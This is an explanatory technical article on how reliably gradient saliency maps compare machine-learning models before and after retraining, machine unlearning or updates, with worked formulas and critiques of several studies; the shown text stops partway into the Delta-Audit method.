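# Comparing Models Before and After a Change with Gradient Saliency Maps: How Reliable Is It?

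## Saliency maps and what comparing two models with them involves

A saliency map scores each part of a single input by its importance to a machine-learning model's output. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels, and the map is usually shown as a heatmap over the picture. For a language model, they are words or fragments of words. Gradient-based maps use derivatives to compute the scores, so a pixel scores highly if a tiny change in its value would change the output a lot. Researchers call any method that scores input features by importance an attribution method, whether or not it uses gradients.

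A saliency map describes one model on one input. Researchers also compare maps from two versions of a model to argue that a change in training altered what the model relies on. In an early example from *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from a search engine, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Its maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers then added male nurses and female doctors to the training set and retrained the classifier. Test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%, and the example maps from the new model highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves. The maps seem to show that the classifier stopped relying on a gender stereotype. Researchers dispute how reliable such comparisons are, and part of the dispute is about what exactly the maps measure.

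### The input gradient

The input gradient is the derivative of a model's output with respect to each input feature, with the weights held fixed. Training uses derivatives with respect to the weights instead. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the input gradient with a linear function of two features, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Raising x₁ by ε changes the output by w₁ε, so the derivative with respect to x₁ is w₁. Likewise, the derivative with respect to x₂ is w₂, so the gradient is (w₁, w₂) at every input.

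If a model computes f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂, its gradient is (3, 1). If retraining changes the model to x₁ + 3x₂, the gradient becomes (1, 3). In this simple case, the change in the map exactly matches the change in the model.

In a deep network the gradient differs from input to input, but Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justify using it with a first-order Taylor expansion. Close to a given image, the class score is approximately a linear function whose weights are the gradient at that image. Their map takes the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel and, for colour images, keeps the largest value among the colour channels.

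Taking absolute values matters more when there are two models. Because differentiation is linear, subtracting the old model's signed gradient from the new one's gives the gradient of the new output minus the old. The difference between two absolute-value maps has no such interpretation, and it hides sign reversals. If the first weight changes from 3 to −3, the absolute map stays the same, even though increasing the feature now lowers the output instead of raising it.

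### Methods built on the gradient

The gradient measures only the effect of small changes, so it can miss a feature that matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, though the whole output is due to x. This effect, called saturation, can make a before-and-after comparison misleading. A feature's score may drop to zero because the new model responds to it so strongly that the output has levelled off.

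**Gradient times input** multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ, to measure how much the feature contributes to the output instead of how sensitive the output is to it. For f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 4), the gradient is (3, 1), which ranks the first feature higher, but the contributions are (3, 4), which add up to the output of 7. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that a feature with value zero always scores zero. If black pixels have the value 0, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

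**Integrated Gradients**, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, deals with saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight line. The line runs from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The baseline is often a black picture for images and an all-zero embedding (the vector that represents a word inside the network) for text. In the saturating example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½ and the feature moves by 2, so the score is ½ × 2 = 1, the full change in output. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral.

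Integrated Gradients scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its output at a baseline. This is one of two forms of a property called completeness described in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). In the other form, the scores sum to the output itself. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), the plain gradient does not satisfy completeness, and gradient times input satisfies it only for linear models.

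By completeness, a map's scores sum to the output's rise above the baseline, so if they sum to 0.9 before an update and 0.4 after it, that rise has fallen by 0.5. But the way the total divides among features depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey work through f(x) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature scores ½, while with (1, 0) the scores are 0 and 1. A comparison of two models therefore needs the same baseline for both, and even this may not be enough, because an input that is neutral for the old model may not be neutral for the new one. The choice of method is also unsettled in theory. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its type that satisfies their axioms, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since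 found counterexamples, and offer new sets of axioms to replace the original ones.

**SmoothGrad** addresses noise. Smilkov and colleagues found that the derivative for a single pixel can swing sharply between two images that a person cannot tell apart. Their remedy is to add random noise to the input many times and average the resulting maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise)

Here M is the original map, n is the number of noisy copies, and the noise is Gaussian. Their maps looked best when the noise had a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and improved little beyond 50 copies. Sarpong and Commey show that, with enough copies, the signed average is the gradient of a blurred version of the model. A variant that averages absolute values is not the gradient of any such model. Using the same noise for both models removes one needless source of difference between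 their maps.

**Grad-CAM** works at a coarser level. It differentiates a class score S with respect to the feature maps of a convolutional layer, usually the last. Each feature map Aₘ is a grid that records where in the image the network has detected some pattern. Averaging the derivative over the Z positions of the grid gives that feature map a weight, and the final map is a weighted sum with the negative values set to zero:

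αₘ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₘ(i, j)

map(i, j) = ReLU(Σₘ αₘAₘ(i, j))

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because those regions probably belong to other classes. For VGG-16, the network behind the doctor and nurse maps, the grid has only 14 × 14 cells, so the method can separate a face from a coat but not details as fine as individual eyelashes. A Grad-CAM map can change between models because the weights αₘ changed or because the feature maps did, and it is impossible to tell which from the map alone.

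### Which output to differentiate

A classifier gives each class an unnormalised score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and during training a loss measures how far those probabilities are from the correct label. A saliency map can use the gradient of a logit, a probability or the loss. Simonyan et al. and Selvaraju et al. use logits, Sundararajan et al. define their method for an output between 0 and 1, and Wang et al. allow either.

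The choice changes the map. Write Sₖ for the logit of class k and pₖ for its probability. The chain rule gives

∂pₖ/∂x = pₖ × (∂Sₖ/∂x − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂Sⱼ/∂x)

where the sum runs over all classes. The logit's gradient concerns class k alone, whereas the probability's gradient also contains the gradients of every rival class. Simonyan and colleagues had this in mind when they chose logits for a related technique, which generates a typical image of a class: an optimiser can raise a probability just by lowering the other classes' scores. For the usual cross-entropy loss, −log pₖ, the gradient is the same bracket with its sign reversed and without the factor pₖ in front. Probability and loss gradients thus depend on how confident the model is, one of several influences on gradient scale, the overall size of a model's gradients.

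Both maps also have to be for the same class. By default, many tools map whichever class the model ranks first. If the old model labels a picture a cat and the new one labels it a dog, their maps explain different outputs, so it is unsurprising if they differ.

### What may have changed between the two models

The smallest change is a new random seed, which alters the initial weights and the order of the training examples but leaves the data and the recipe the same. Retraining variation means the differences between models that result from a new seed or from trivial changes in the data. Other comparisons involve retraining on altered data, as in the doctor and nurse case, or fine-tuning, which continues training from the existing weights on new examples.

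Machine unlearning, a separate group of changes, alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on chosen examples, called the forget set. The standard for success is the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls retraining the gold standard but stresses how much computation it takes. In its test of forgetting a random 10% of a small image dataset, retraining took 43 minutes, while every approximate method took less than four. Approximate methods start from the original weights. Some fine-tune on the remaining data, or on the forget set with random labels. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, and influence methods estimate how the weights would differ without those examples and adjust them accordingly.

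The weights from which the new model's training starts affect which causes a comparison can isolate. Fine-tuning and approximate unlearning start from the original model's weights, whereas retraining from scratch with a new seed does not. A retrained model's maps may therefore differ from the original's because of the missing data, the new seed or both.

Unlearning research also uses "saliency" in another sense. The "weight saliency" of Fan and colleagues ranks a model's weights rather than the parts of an input. They differentiate a loss on the forget set with respect to each weight, mark the weights whose gradient exceeds a threshold (the median works well), and let unlearning modify only those. In the linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient with respect to the inputs is (w₁, w₂), while the gradient with respect to the weights is (x₁, x₂). Weight saliency helps decide which weights to edit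 but doesn't show which pixels the edited model uses.

### Measuring the difference between two maps

**Spearman rank correlation**, one of four common measures, ranks the n features within each map and compares the ranks. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σdᵢ²/(n(n² − 1)), where dᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks. It ranges from 1 when the order is the same to −1 when it is reversed. Adebayo and colleagues compute it both with and without absolute values, which can give different results when features change sign between the maps.

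**Top-k overlap** is the share of the k highest-scoring features that the two maps have in common. Unlike Spearman correlation, it ignores the order of the many features with scores near zero. Its value depends on k, though, and two unrelated maps of n features will share a fraction k/n of their top features on average.

The **structural similarity index**, or SSIM, comes from image processing. It compares two maps patch by patch and averages the results. For a patch with means m₁ and m₂, variances s₁² and s₂², and covariance s₁₂, it is

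SSIM = [2m₁m₂/(m₁² + m₂²)] × [2s₁₂/(s₁² + s₂²)]

apart from small constants that prevent division by zero.

**Jensen-Shannon divergence** compares two maps as probability distributions. Dividing each absolute score by its map's total gives shares pᵢ for one map and qᵢ for the other, with averages mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2. The divergence is ½Σpᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½Σqᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ). It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when no feature has a nonzero score in both maps.

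The linear model shows how a map's overall size affects the measures. The table compares the map (3, 1) with (6, 2), the same pattern at twice the size, and with (1, 3), the pattern reversed. It also includes Euclidean distance for contrast.

| Measure | (3, 1) and (6, 2) | (3, 1) and (1, 3) | Ignores overall size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 1 | −1 | Yes |
| Top-1 overlap | 1 | 0 | Yes |
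| SSIM, constants omitted | 0.64 | −1 | No, unless the maps are normalised first |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Euclidean distance | 3.16 | 2.83 | No |

The doubled map is further from the original than the reversed one is, measured by Euclidean distance. Dividing each map by its largest absolute score fixes this but discards the information in the total. Adebayo and colleagues rescale maps to the range −1 to 1 for display and acknowledge that this hides the completeness of Integrated Gradients. Normalising also leaves SSIM sensitive to noise. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022) proves that uncorrelated random maps score very low on SSIM even after normalisation, so a low value may come from a noisy method rather than a changed model.

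### Three readings of a difference

If two models' maps differ on one of these measures, the most direct interpretation is that the model's reliance on a feature changed. Reliance is how much the output depends on a feature, which can be measured by changing or removing the feature. If this interpretation is right for the doctor and nurse maps, covering the face should affect the retrained classifier's output less than the old one's.

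A more cautious researcher would compare only the normalised pattern, using ranks or shares and disregarding totals. Gradient scale can differ between models for reasons unrelated to which features matter. The shift from face to coat would still count as a finding, but a halving of every score would not.

Sceptics hold that, without further tests, a difference between maps is no evidence that the model now relies on different features. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed might produce maps that differ just as much. The method might also fail a sanity check, which tests whether its maps change when someone randomises the model's weights or training labels. Even if the maps are stable across seeds and the method passes the check, a map might highlight a coat that can be removed without changing the prediction. On this view, the doctor and nurse maps are a reason to cover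 some faces and train with a few more seeds, but they support no conclusion about the stereotype until those tests are done.

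## The case for saliency as a check that data was removed

The usual evidence for machine unlearning is accuracy on the forget set, but a model may misclassify the images it was supposed to forget and still respond to what is in them. Pujol Vidal, Johansen and colleagues (2024) ask in *Verifying Machine Unlearning with Explainable AI* whether unlearning removes an unwanted pattern or only re-maps it through different layers of the model. They argue that a saliency map can help tell these cases apart. If a forgotten person's face still stands out in the map, the model presumably still responds to the face, even if it no longer outputs the right name.

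Whether data was removed matters most to outsiders. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, distinguishes the data owner who requests removal, the provider who carries it out, and the auditor who judges whether the data still influences the model. It cites earlier work in which a model passed one test of unlearning and failed another, and warns that a provider could report only the flattering result. A saliency heatmap is attractive here because a regulator or data owner can look at it without training in statistics.

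### What accuracy can miss

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification*, measured how often the true class of a misclassified image is still among the model's plausible answers. They used conformal prediction, which replaces a model's single answer with a set of plausible classes. From 2,000 images the model had never seen, they found the probability threshold that the true class met 95% of the time. The set for any other image contains every class that meets this threshold. They call it fake forgetting when the model misclassifies an image it was meant to forget but the true class is still in the set.

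In one test, Shi and colleagues removed a random 5,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. A model fine-tuned on the remaining data misclassified 192 of the 5,000, and for 112 of these (58%) the true class was still in the prediction set. But the same was true of 132 of the retrained reference model's 431 errors (31%), and of 57% of its errors when the researchers removed half the training data. The reference model was never trained on the forgotten images, so it must have learned their classes from similar pictures. They accept that this does not count as fake forgetting.

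A response to forgotten content therefore suggests incomplete removal only if it is stronger than the reference model's. The same applies to saliency maps, because if a model has learned about dogs from other pictures, its map of a forgotten dog picture will probably highlight the dog.

### Unlearning to count people

Pujol Vidal and colleagues tested their idea on about a million thermal images from a camera above a harbour front. They trained a network to count the people, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles in each image. They then subtracted the people from the labels and used four unlearning methods to adapt the network to the new counts. The people stayed in the images, so the network had to lose the ability to count people rather than the influence of particular examples. The retrained reference here is a network trained from scratch on the new labels.

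All four methods end by fine-tuning on the new labels, and Finetune does only that. Prune first removes the 95% of convolutional and fully connected weights with the smallest absolute values, while Reinit resets those weights to new initial values. Confuse first adds random noise to the convolutional weights.

The maps in this study come from SIDU (Similarity Difference and Uniqueness), a method that does not use gradients. SIDU turns the feature maps of the last convolutional layer into masks, then weights each mask by how much altering that feature changes the output and by how distinctive the feature is. The team preferred it partly because a region can strongly influence a prediction and still have a gradient of zero. The study is therefore evidence about heatmaps as a check on unlearning, but only indirect evidence about gradient maps.

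The researchers define two measures. Heatmap Coverage is the average share of a map's heat that falls on chosen objects:

HC = (1/N) × Σⱼ sum(Hⱼ ⊙ Mⱼ) / sum(Hⱼ)

Hⱼ is the heatmap for image j, and Mⱼ is a mask with the value 1 inside the boxes around the chosen objects and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Attention Shift is the standard deviation, across pixels, of the difference between the unlearned model's map Uⱼ and the original model's map Oⱼ, averaged over images:

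AS = (1/N) × Σⱼ std(Uⱼ − Oⱼ)

The table gives the results, with Heatmap Coverage as a percentage.

| Model | Mean counting error | Heat on people | Heat on other objects | Attention Shift (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.04 | 0.398% | 0.390% | – |
| Retrained reference | 0.55 | 0.122% | 0.330% | 2.09 |
| Finetune | 0.61 | 0.280% | 0.683% | 1.43 |
| Prune | 0.61 | 0.251% | 0.643% | 1.39 |
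| Reinit | 0.57 | 0.221% | 0.546% | 1.49 |
| Confuse | 0.59 | 0.199% | 0.763% | 1.49 |

The maps distinguish models with nearly the same counting error. Finetune and Confuse differ by only 0.02 in mean error, but Finetune's maps put 40% more of their heat on people.

Pujol Vidal and colleagues also conclude from the last column that some attention to people remains in the unlearned models, since no unlearned model's maps shifted as much as the reference's. This doesn't follow, because the reference also started from fresh random weights and trained for ten epochs (passes through the data), whereas the unlearned models started from the original weights and trained for three. Either difference could move heat around the image for reasons unrelated to people, and Attention Shift measures movement anywhere in the image. For example, Prune has the smallest shift of the four methods, yet its maps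 put less heat on people than Finetune's do.

A simple control would be to train another network from scratch on the original labels, with a new random seed, and measure its shift. If this network, which still counts people, also shifted by about 2 × 10⁻⁵, the reference's larger shift could be ordinary retraining variation.

Heat on people is better evidence, since it at least measures the right part of the image. The reference scores 0.122%, well below all four methods. But its maps also put less heat on the objects it is supposed to count, so its heat is more spread out. Dividing heat on people by heat on other objects gives 1.02 for the original model, 0.37 for the reference, between 0.39 and 0.41 for Finetune, Prune and Reinit, and 0.26 for Confuse. By this ratio, three methods nearly match the reference and Confuse falls below it, which would suggest that little or no excess attention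 to people remains.

For every model, less than 1% of the heat falls inside the boxes. The objects are small, and a uniform map would score the fraction of the image that the boxes cover. Without that fraction, it is hard to tell whether 0.2% means that a model attends to people or ignores them.

A further problem is that, by the researchers' own description, the reference's example maps show significant attention to areas where people are present, as the original model's do. A network that has never learned to count people might still respond to them, perhaps because people often ride the bicycles it counts, or because it has to tell people apart from the objects it counts. Painting a person out of the image and checking whether the count falls would be a more direct test. Pujol Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the heatmaps reflect the regions that matter, and that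 researchers have not agreed on how to establish this.

### Grad-CAM maps of forgotten images

Several unlearning papers use Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, to illustrate results that they establish mainly by other means. According to *Synthetic Forgetting without Access* (2025), for example, Grad-CAM maps "further confirm" that its method removes knowledge of forgotten classes.

Shi and colleagues show saliency maps for two forgotten images, a wok and a pair of swimming trunks. They compare the original model, a fine-tuned model, and a model unlearned with their own method, CPU, which adds a loss that pushes the true class out of the conformal set. The fine-tuned and CPU models both misclassify the images. The fine-tuned model's maps still centre on the object, and its conformal sets still contain the true class. With CPU, the true class leaves the set and the highlighted region moves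 away from the object. They conclude that removing the true class from the set improves forgetting.

The two images fit their argument, but the comparison leaves out the retrained reference. When the team removed a random 10% of images from Tiny ImageNet, the source of these images, the reference still classified about 85% of the forgotten images correctly. For a typical image in that test, successful unlearning would produce a map centred on the object, and a map that avoids the object could mean that the method had removed too much. If the forget set is a whole class, such as woks, the reference has no examples of that class to learn from, and the fine-tuned model's maps look more suspicious.

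*Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues, 2026) does include a retrained reference model. Its method scores each neuron by its importance to the forget set and to the remaining data, resets the neurons that matter mainly for the forget set, and then fine-tunes the model. The paper shows saliency maps for four CIFAR-10 images: a forgotten bird, a car from the test set, a forgotten ship, and the retained ship most similar to it. The original model classifies the bird correctly, while the unlearned and reference models both classify it as a cat. The researchers interpret this agreement as a sign that the model forgot in the right way.

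The car is the most informative of the four. The original model classifies it correctly with a confidence of 0.998, but its Grad-CAM map is almost blank. The unlearned model's confidence is lower, at 0.672, yet its map clearly follows the car's edges and body lines. The reference has a similar map and a confidence of 0.991. The researchers attribute the blank map to their use of an early layer and suggest that deeper layers drive the original model's decision. Grad-CAM's formula could also explain it, because the method averages positive and negative derivatives, which can cancel, and sets any negative total to zero. Whatever the cause, a model can classify an object with high confidence while its map is almost blank, so a faded map of a forgotten image does not establish that the model has stopped recognising it.

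With so few images, the conclusion also depends heavily on interpretation. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues interpret stronger activation for the car after unlearning as the recovery of useful features, and sparser activation for the forgotten ship as reduced reliance on old ones. They describe the original model's map of the bird as "sparse" in a caption but "broad" in the text. Both interpretations may be right, but the researchers made them after seeing the maps, and four images are too few to show how often the pattern holds.

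### Five measures for graph networks

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations, using each node's features and those of its neighbours. In *Forget and Explain*, Ahsan, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a before-and-after check for such models whose results are numbers instead of example pictures. They apply the plain gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues to the loss, so a node's score a is the size of the loss's gradient with respect to that node's features. They combine it with two measures that do not use gradients.

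| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Residual Attribution | Forgotten nodes' share of the total score after unlearning |
| Heatmap Shift | Average of \|a before − a after\| over all nodes |
| Explainability Score Deviation | The same average over the forgotten nodes only |
| Graph Edit Distance | Number of links that appear in only one of the two local graphs, before and after, around the forgotten nodes |
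| Graph Rule Shift | Number of rules before minus number after, in a decision tree fitted to imitate the model |

Ahsan and colleagues used four methods to remove a random 5% of nodes from each of five datasets. On the citation dataset Cora, with one of their two network types, Residual Attribution fell from about 4.8% to zero for full retraining and GNNDelete. It rose from 4.7% to 5.3% for GraphEditor and stayed near 5% for IDEA. Heatmap Shift was about 0.016 for retraining and GNNDelete, and 0.006 or less for GraphEditor and IDEA. They conclude that retraining and GNNDelete forget almost completely, GraphEditor forgets partially, and IDEA leaves traces of the data.

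Most of this pattern depends on whether a method deletes the nodes from the graph. A deleted node cannot receive any attribution, so Residual Attribution is zero by construction, as the researchers point out. Graph Edit Distance compares the graphs without using the model. Its average is the same for retraining and GNNDelete on every dataset, and it is zero for IDEA. If a deleted node's later score counts as zero, Explainability Score Deviation is the node's average score before deletion.

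IDEA's 5% is also weak evidence of remaining influence. A random 5% of nodes should receive roughly 5% of the total score even if the model never trained on them, because they still supply information about their neighbours.

Heatmap Shift contains information about how the model treats the remaining nodes. Ahsan and colleagues note that its values depend on the scale of the gradients, so they compare them only within a dataset. But gradient scale can also differ between the models before and after unlearning on the same dataset.

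The researchers also ran a membership-inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to infer whether an example was in its training data. The attack scored between 0.50 and 0.56 for all models, before and after unlearning, where 0.5 is chance. For retraining on Cora, the score went from 0.520 to 0.525. Because the scores were close to chance even before unlearning, they can hardly confirm or contradict the saliency maps.

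### Unlearning by shrinking input gradients

*Remaining-Data-Free Machine Unlearning by Suppressing Sample Contribution* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation, which the studies above do not, of why training on an example should leave a trace in the gradient at that example. It builds an unlearning method, MU-Mis, on that explanation.

In this argument, an image contributes to training if changing it slightly would have produced a slightly different model. Changing an image that wasn't in the training set would have made no difference. The derivative of the trained model with respect to a training image therefore measures the image's contribution, but computing it exactly would mean differentiating through the entire training process.

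To approximate it, the researchers write the trained model f as the untrained model f₀ plus the effects of all the training steps:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) − η × Σₖ Σᵢ gₖ(x)ᵀ gₖ(xᵢ) rᵢ

Here η is the learning rate, gₖ(x) is the derivative of the output at x with respect to the weights at step k, and rᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output for training image xᵢ. Differentiating with respect to x gives the input gradient, and differentiating with respect to xᵢ gives that image's contribution. When x is the training image xᵢ, the two derivatives share a term from pairing the image with itself. The input gradient at a training image therefore contains the image's own contribution, along with the gradient of the untrained model and the effects of the other training images.

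Cheng and colleagues argue that the image's own contribution dominates. The untrained model's gradients are tiny, with a norm (overall size) of around 10⁻⁴, compared with 10³ after training. They use a small network to argue that each of the other training images has a much smaller effect than the image itself. This is the weakest step, because a training set can contain tens of thousands of other images, and their small effects may add up.

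A direct comparison of models supports the idea more firmly. For each forgotten image, the researchers compared the original model with the retrained reference. In the reference, the gradient of the correct class's logit was generally smaller, and the gradients of the other logits were generally larger. The gap between the correct class's gradient and the others was consistently smaller in the reference across several unlearning tasks. This is unsurprising when the forget set is a whole class, because the reference never learned to raise that class's logit. The result is more informative when the forget set is a random subset, because the reference has then learned every class from other images.

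One of their findings fits the theory less well. They describe an image's contribution as similar to its memorisation, meaning how much training on the image changes the model's prediction for it. Highly memorised images should then have the largest gaps, but the researchers report smaller gaps for them than for other images.

MU-Mis tries to undo the effect of training by minimising this loss over the N images in the forget set:

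L = (1/N) × Σ (‖∇ₓf_c(x)‖² − ‖∇ₓf_c′(x)‖²)

Here f_c is the logit of the correct class and f_c′ is the logit of another class, which the method usually picks at random each time. Minimising L shrinks the first gradient and enlarges the second, though in practice both fall at first and then the second recovers. The method stops once the second gradient has passed its lowest point and reached a preset fraction or multiple of its starting size. MU-Mis needs none of the remaining training data, and it removed a class from CIFAR-100 in 30 seconds, compared with about two hours for retraining.

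Cheng and colleagues also show Grad-CAM maps for a face-recognition model. Before unlearning, the maps for the forgotten person's images mainly highlight the face. Afterwards, this highlighting weakens, disappears or moves to the background, while the maps for other people stay the same. The researchers present this as confirmation that MU-Mis works.

### Checking a method with the quantity it minimises

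The obvious objection is that MU-Mis minimises input gradients, so a fainter gradient map shows only that the optimisation succeeded. Gradients can shrink without the model forgetting anything, for example when the output saturates. Xue and colleagues describe a similar problem with methods that train a model to evade membership inference, because their success depends heavily on the attack used.

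MU-Mis minimises the gradient with respect to the pixels, whereas Grad-CAM uses the gradient with respect to a layer's feature maps. By the chain rule, the pixel gradient is the feature-map gradient multiplied by the derivative of the feature maps with respect to the pixels, so one way to shrink the pixel gradient is to shrink the gradient that Grad-CAM uses. The loss controls only the total size of the gradient and does not reward a shift to the background, so the map's movement away from the face is somewhat more informative than its fading. Even this movement may be a side effect, because once the face's scores are close to zero, weak remaining scores elsewhere will dominate a map that is rescaled for display.

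Accuracy and membership inference are more independent checks because they use the model's outputs. The table shows results for removing one class (rockets), one subclass (sea, within a broader class) and a random 10% of images. The score for the first membership inference attack is how many forgotten images it identifies as training data. The score for the second is how well an attacker can tell forgotten images from unseen ones, where chance is 50% for the random subset.

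| Forget set | Model | Accuracy on forget set | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets | Original | 86% | 95% | 73% |
| | Retrained reference | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| | MU-Mis | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Sea | Original | 97% | 92% | 64% |
| | Retrained reference | 80% | 53% | 47% |
| | MU-Mis | 80% | 1% | 53% |
| Random 10% | Original | 100% | 93% | 57% |
| | Retrained reference | 95% | 85% | 50% |
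| | MU-Mis | 97% | 83% | 53% |

The accuracies are good evidence for MU-Mis. Shrinking gradients does not by itself guarantee that a model will recognise no rockets but still recognise 80% of the sea images, as the reference does. The second attack also gives results fairly close to the reference's on all three tasks.

The first attack is harder to interpret. For the sea images, the reference scores 53% and MU-Mis 1%, so the unlearned model does not behave like one that never saw them, although Cheng and colleagues treat a low score as good for privacy. In another experiment, they only enlarged the gradients of the other classes. The attack's score fell to zero, but the model still classified 75% of the forgotten class correctly. A model can therefore score low on this attack after forgetting almost nothing. For the random subset, another table in the paper gives MU-Mis a score of 33% instead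 of 83%.

The evidence that MU-Mis forgets therefore comes from the accuracies and the second attack, and its Grad-CAM maps add little. A more independent check would apply a method that does not use gradients, such as SIDU, to both the MU-Mis model and the retrained reference. Researchers can also examine the model's internal features, as *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) does by training simple classifiers on them.

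## The case for saliency as an audit of retraining and updates

Most changes to a model involve no forget set. A company might retrain a classifier on newer data, change a setting or fine-tune it for a new task, then deploy it if its test accuracy holds up. The argument for also comparing saliency maps is that two versions with similar accuracy may rely on different features.

Suppose two features are always equal in the test data. A model that computes f(x) = x₁ and an update that computes f(x) = x₂ then have the same outputs and accuracy on that data. But their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and subtracting the old from the new gives (−1, 1), which shows that the model switched from the first feature to the second. The two models' outputs would differ once the features did, for example after a hospital bought a new scanner.

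Such switches can happen in real training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with similar error on the usual test data. These models may behave differently on other data, and *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) cites evidence that this happens even with models trained with different random seeds.

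A map of the updated model alone would not reveal a switch, because it cannot show which features were important before the update. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on bad medical advice, after which it recommended urgent care much less often in emergencies. They applied Integrated Gradients to a prompt that mentioned a mild headache. In the fine-tuned model, "headache" had the highest score, but the score for "mild" had risen most. The score for "mild" also rose most with three different fine-tuning seeds.

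This fits the training data, which played down symptoms, but the researchers call such differences "primarily correlational". A direct test would be to delete "mild" from the prompt and compare how much each model's advice changes.

### Ink marks in images of skin

Doctors often mark the site of a skin biopsy with ink, and a classifier may learn to use the ink as a clue to the diagnosis. In *Global Saliency*, an early study of whether saliency maps can detect this, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019) collected 12,563 clinical images in seven diagnostic classes. In this baseline dataset, the share of images with ink ranged from 48% for moles to 76% for actinic keratosis, a precancerous condition. From it they built two more training sets in which ink carried no information about the class. In the "unbiased" set, 66% of the images in every class had ink, and in the "ink-only" set every image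 did.

The team trained the same type of network on each set. Average AUROC, which measures how well a model separates classes (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.757 for the baseline model, 0.746 for the unbiased model and 0.753 for the ink-only model. These scores alone would not have shown which model had learned from biased data.

To compare the models' use of ink, a second network located the ink pixels A in each image X. The researchers then averaged the saliency g over those pixels:

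m(X) = (1/|A|) × Σ g(i, j), summed over the pixels (i, j) in A

They call the average of m over many images "global saliency." They computed it for each class with two kinds of map, Grad-CAM and a variant of gradient times input in which the classes compete for each pixel.

If the baseline model had learned to associate ink with some diagnoses more than others, its ink saliency should vary more between classes than the unbiased model's. The variance between classes was higher for the baseline model (0.007 versus 0.003), but the difference was not significant (P = 0.33 on Levene's test, which compares variances). With seven classes, the test could detect only a large difference, so the result doesn't rule out the effect.

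The result also depended on how the researchers summarised the maps. Besides the average, they measured the share of the most salient 2% of pixels that lay on ink. By this measure, the baseline model still stood out with Grad-CAM but looked much like the other two with the competitive maps.

Pfau and colleagues infer that the baseline model treats ink as evidence for melanoma and for seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. As they included images with higher ink saliency, accuracy rose for these two classes and fell for the rest, which supports this inference. The result is puzzling because only 58% of the baseline images in each of these two classes had ink, less than in most other classes, so the correlation in the training data would make ink evidence against them. The researchers suggest that the model may confuse ink with skin pigment, and say that this needs further experiments.

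The study's best evidence that the models used ink differently comes from changing the images. The researchers replaced everything except the ink with the image's average colour, which removed the lesion. The baseline model kept its prediction for 52% of images. The unbiased model switched to "Other" for 79%, so it kept its prediction for at most 21%. This result agrees with the saliency comparison and doesn't depend on gradients.

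An appendix gives a reason for caution when comparing raw saliency between models. The scores in a competitive map sum approximately to the model's confidence, a property called completeness, so Pfau and colleagues expected two models with the same distribution of confidence to have the same distribution of saliency. They tested the unbiased and ink-only models with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired values, and found no significant difference in confidence (P = 0.67) but a clear difference in saliency (P < 0.0001).

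They concluded that researchers must normalise saliency separately for each model, even when the models have comparable confidence. In their main comparison, they expressed each model's saliency in standard deviations from that model's average over all pixels and images.

### Subtracting attributions feature by feature

Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, turn the comparison into a general procedure for checking updates. For an old model A and a new model B, they subtract one set of attributions from the other:

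Δφ(x) = φ_B(x) − φ_A(x)

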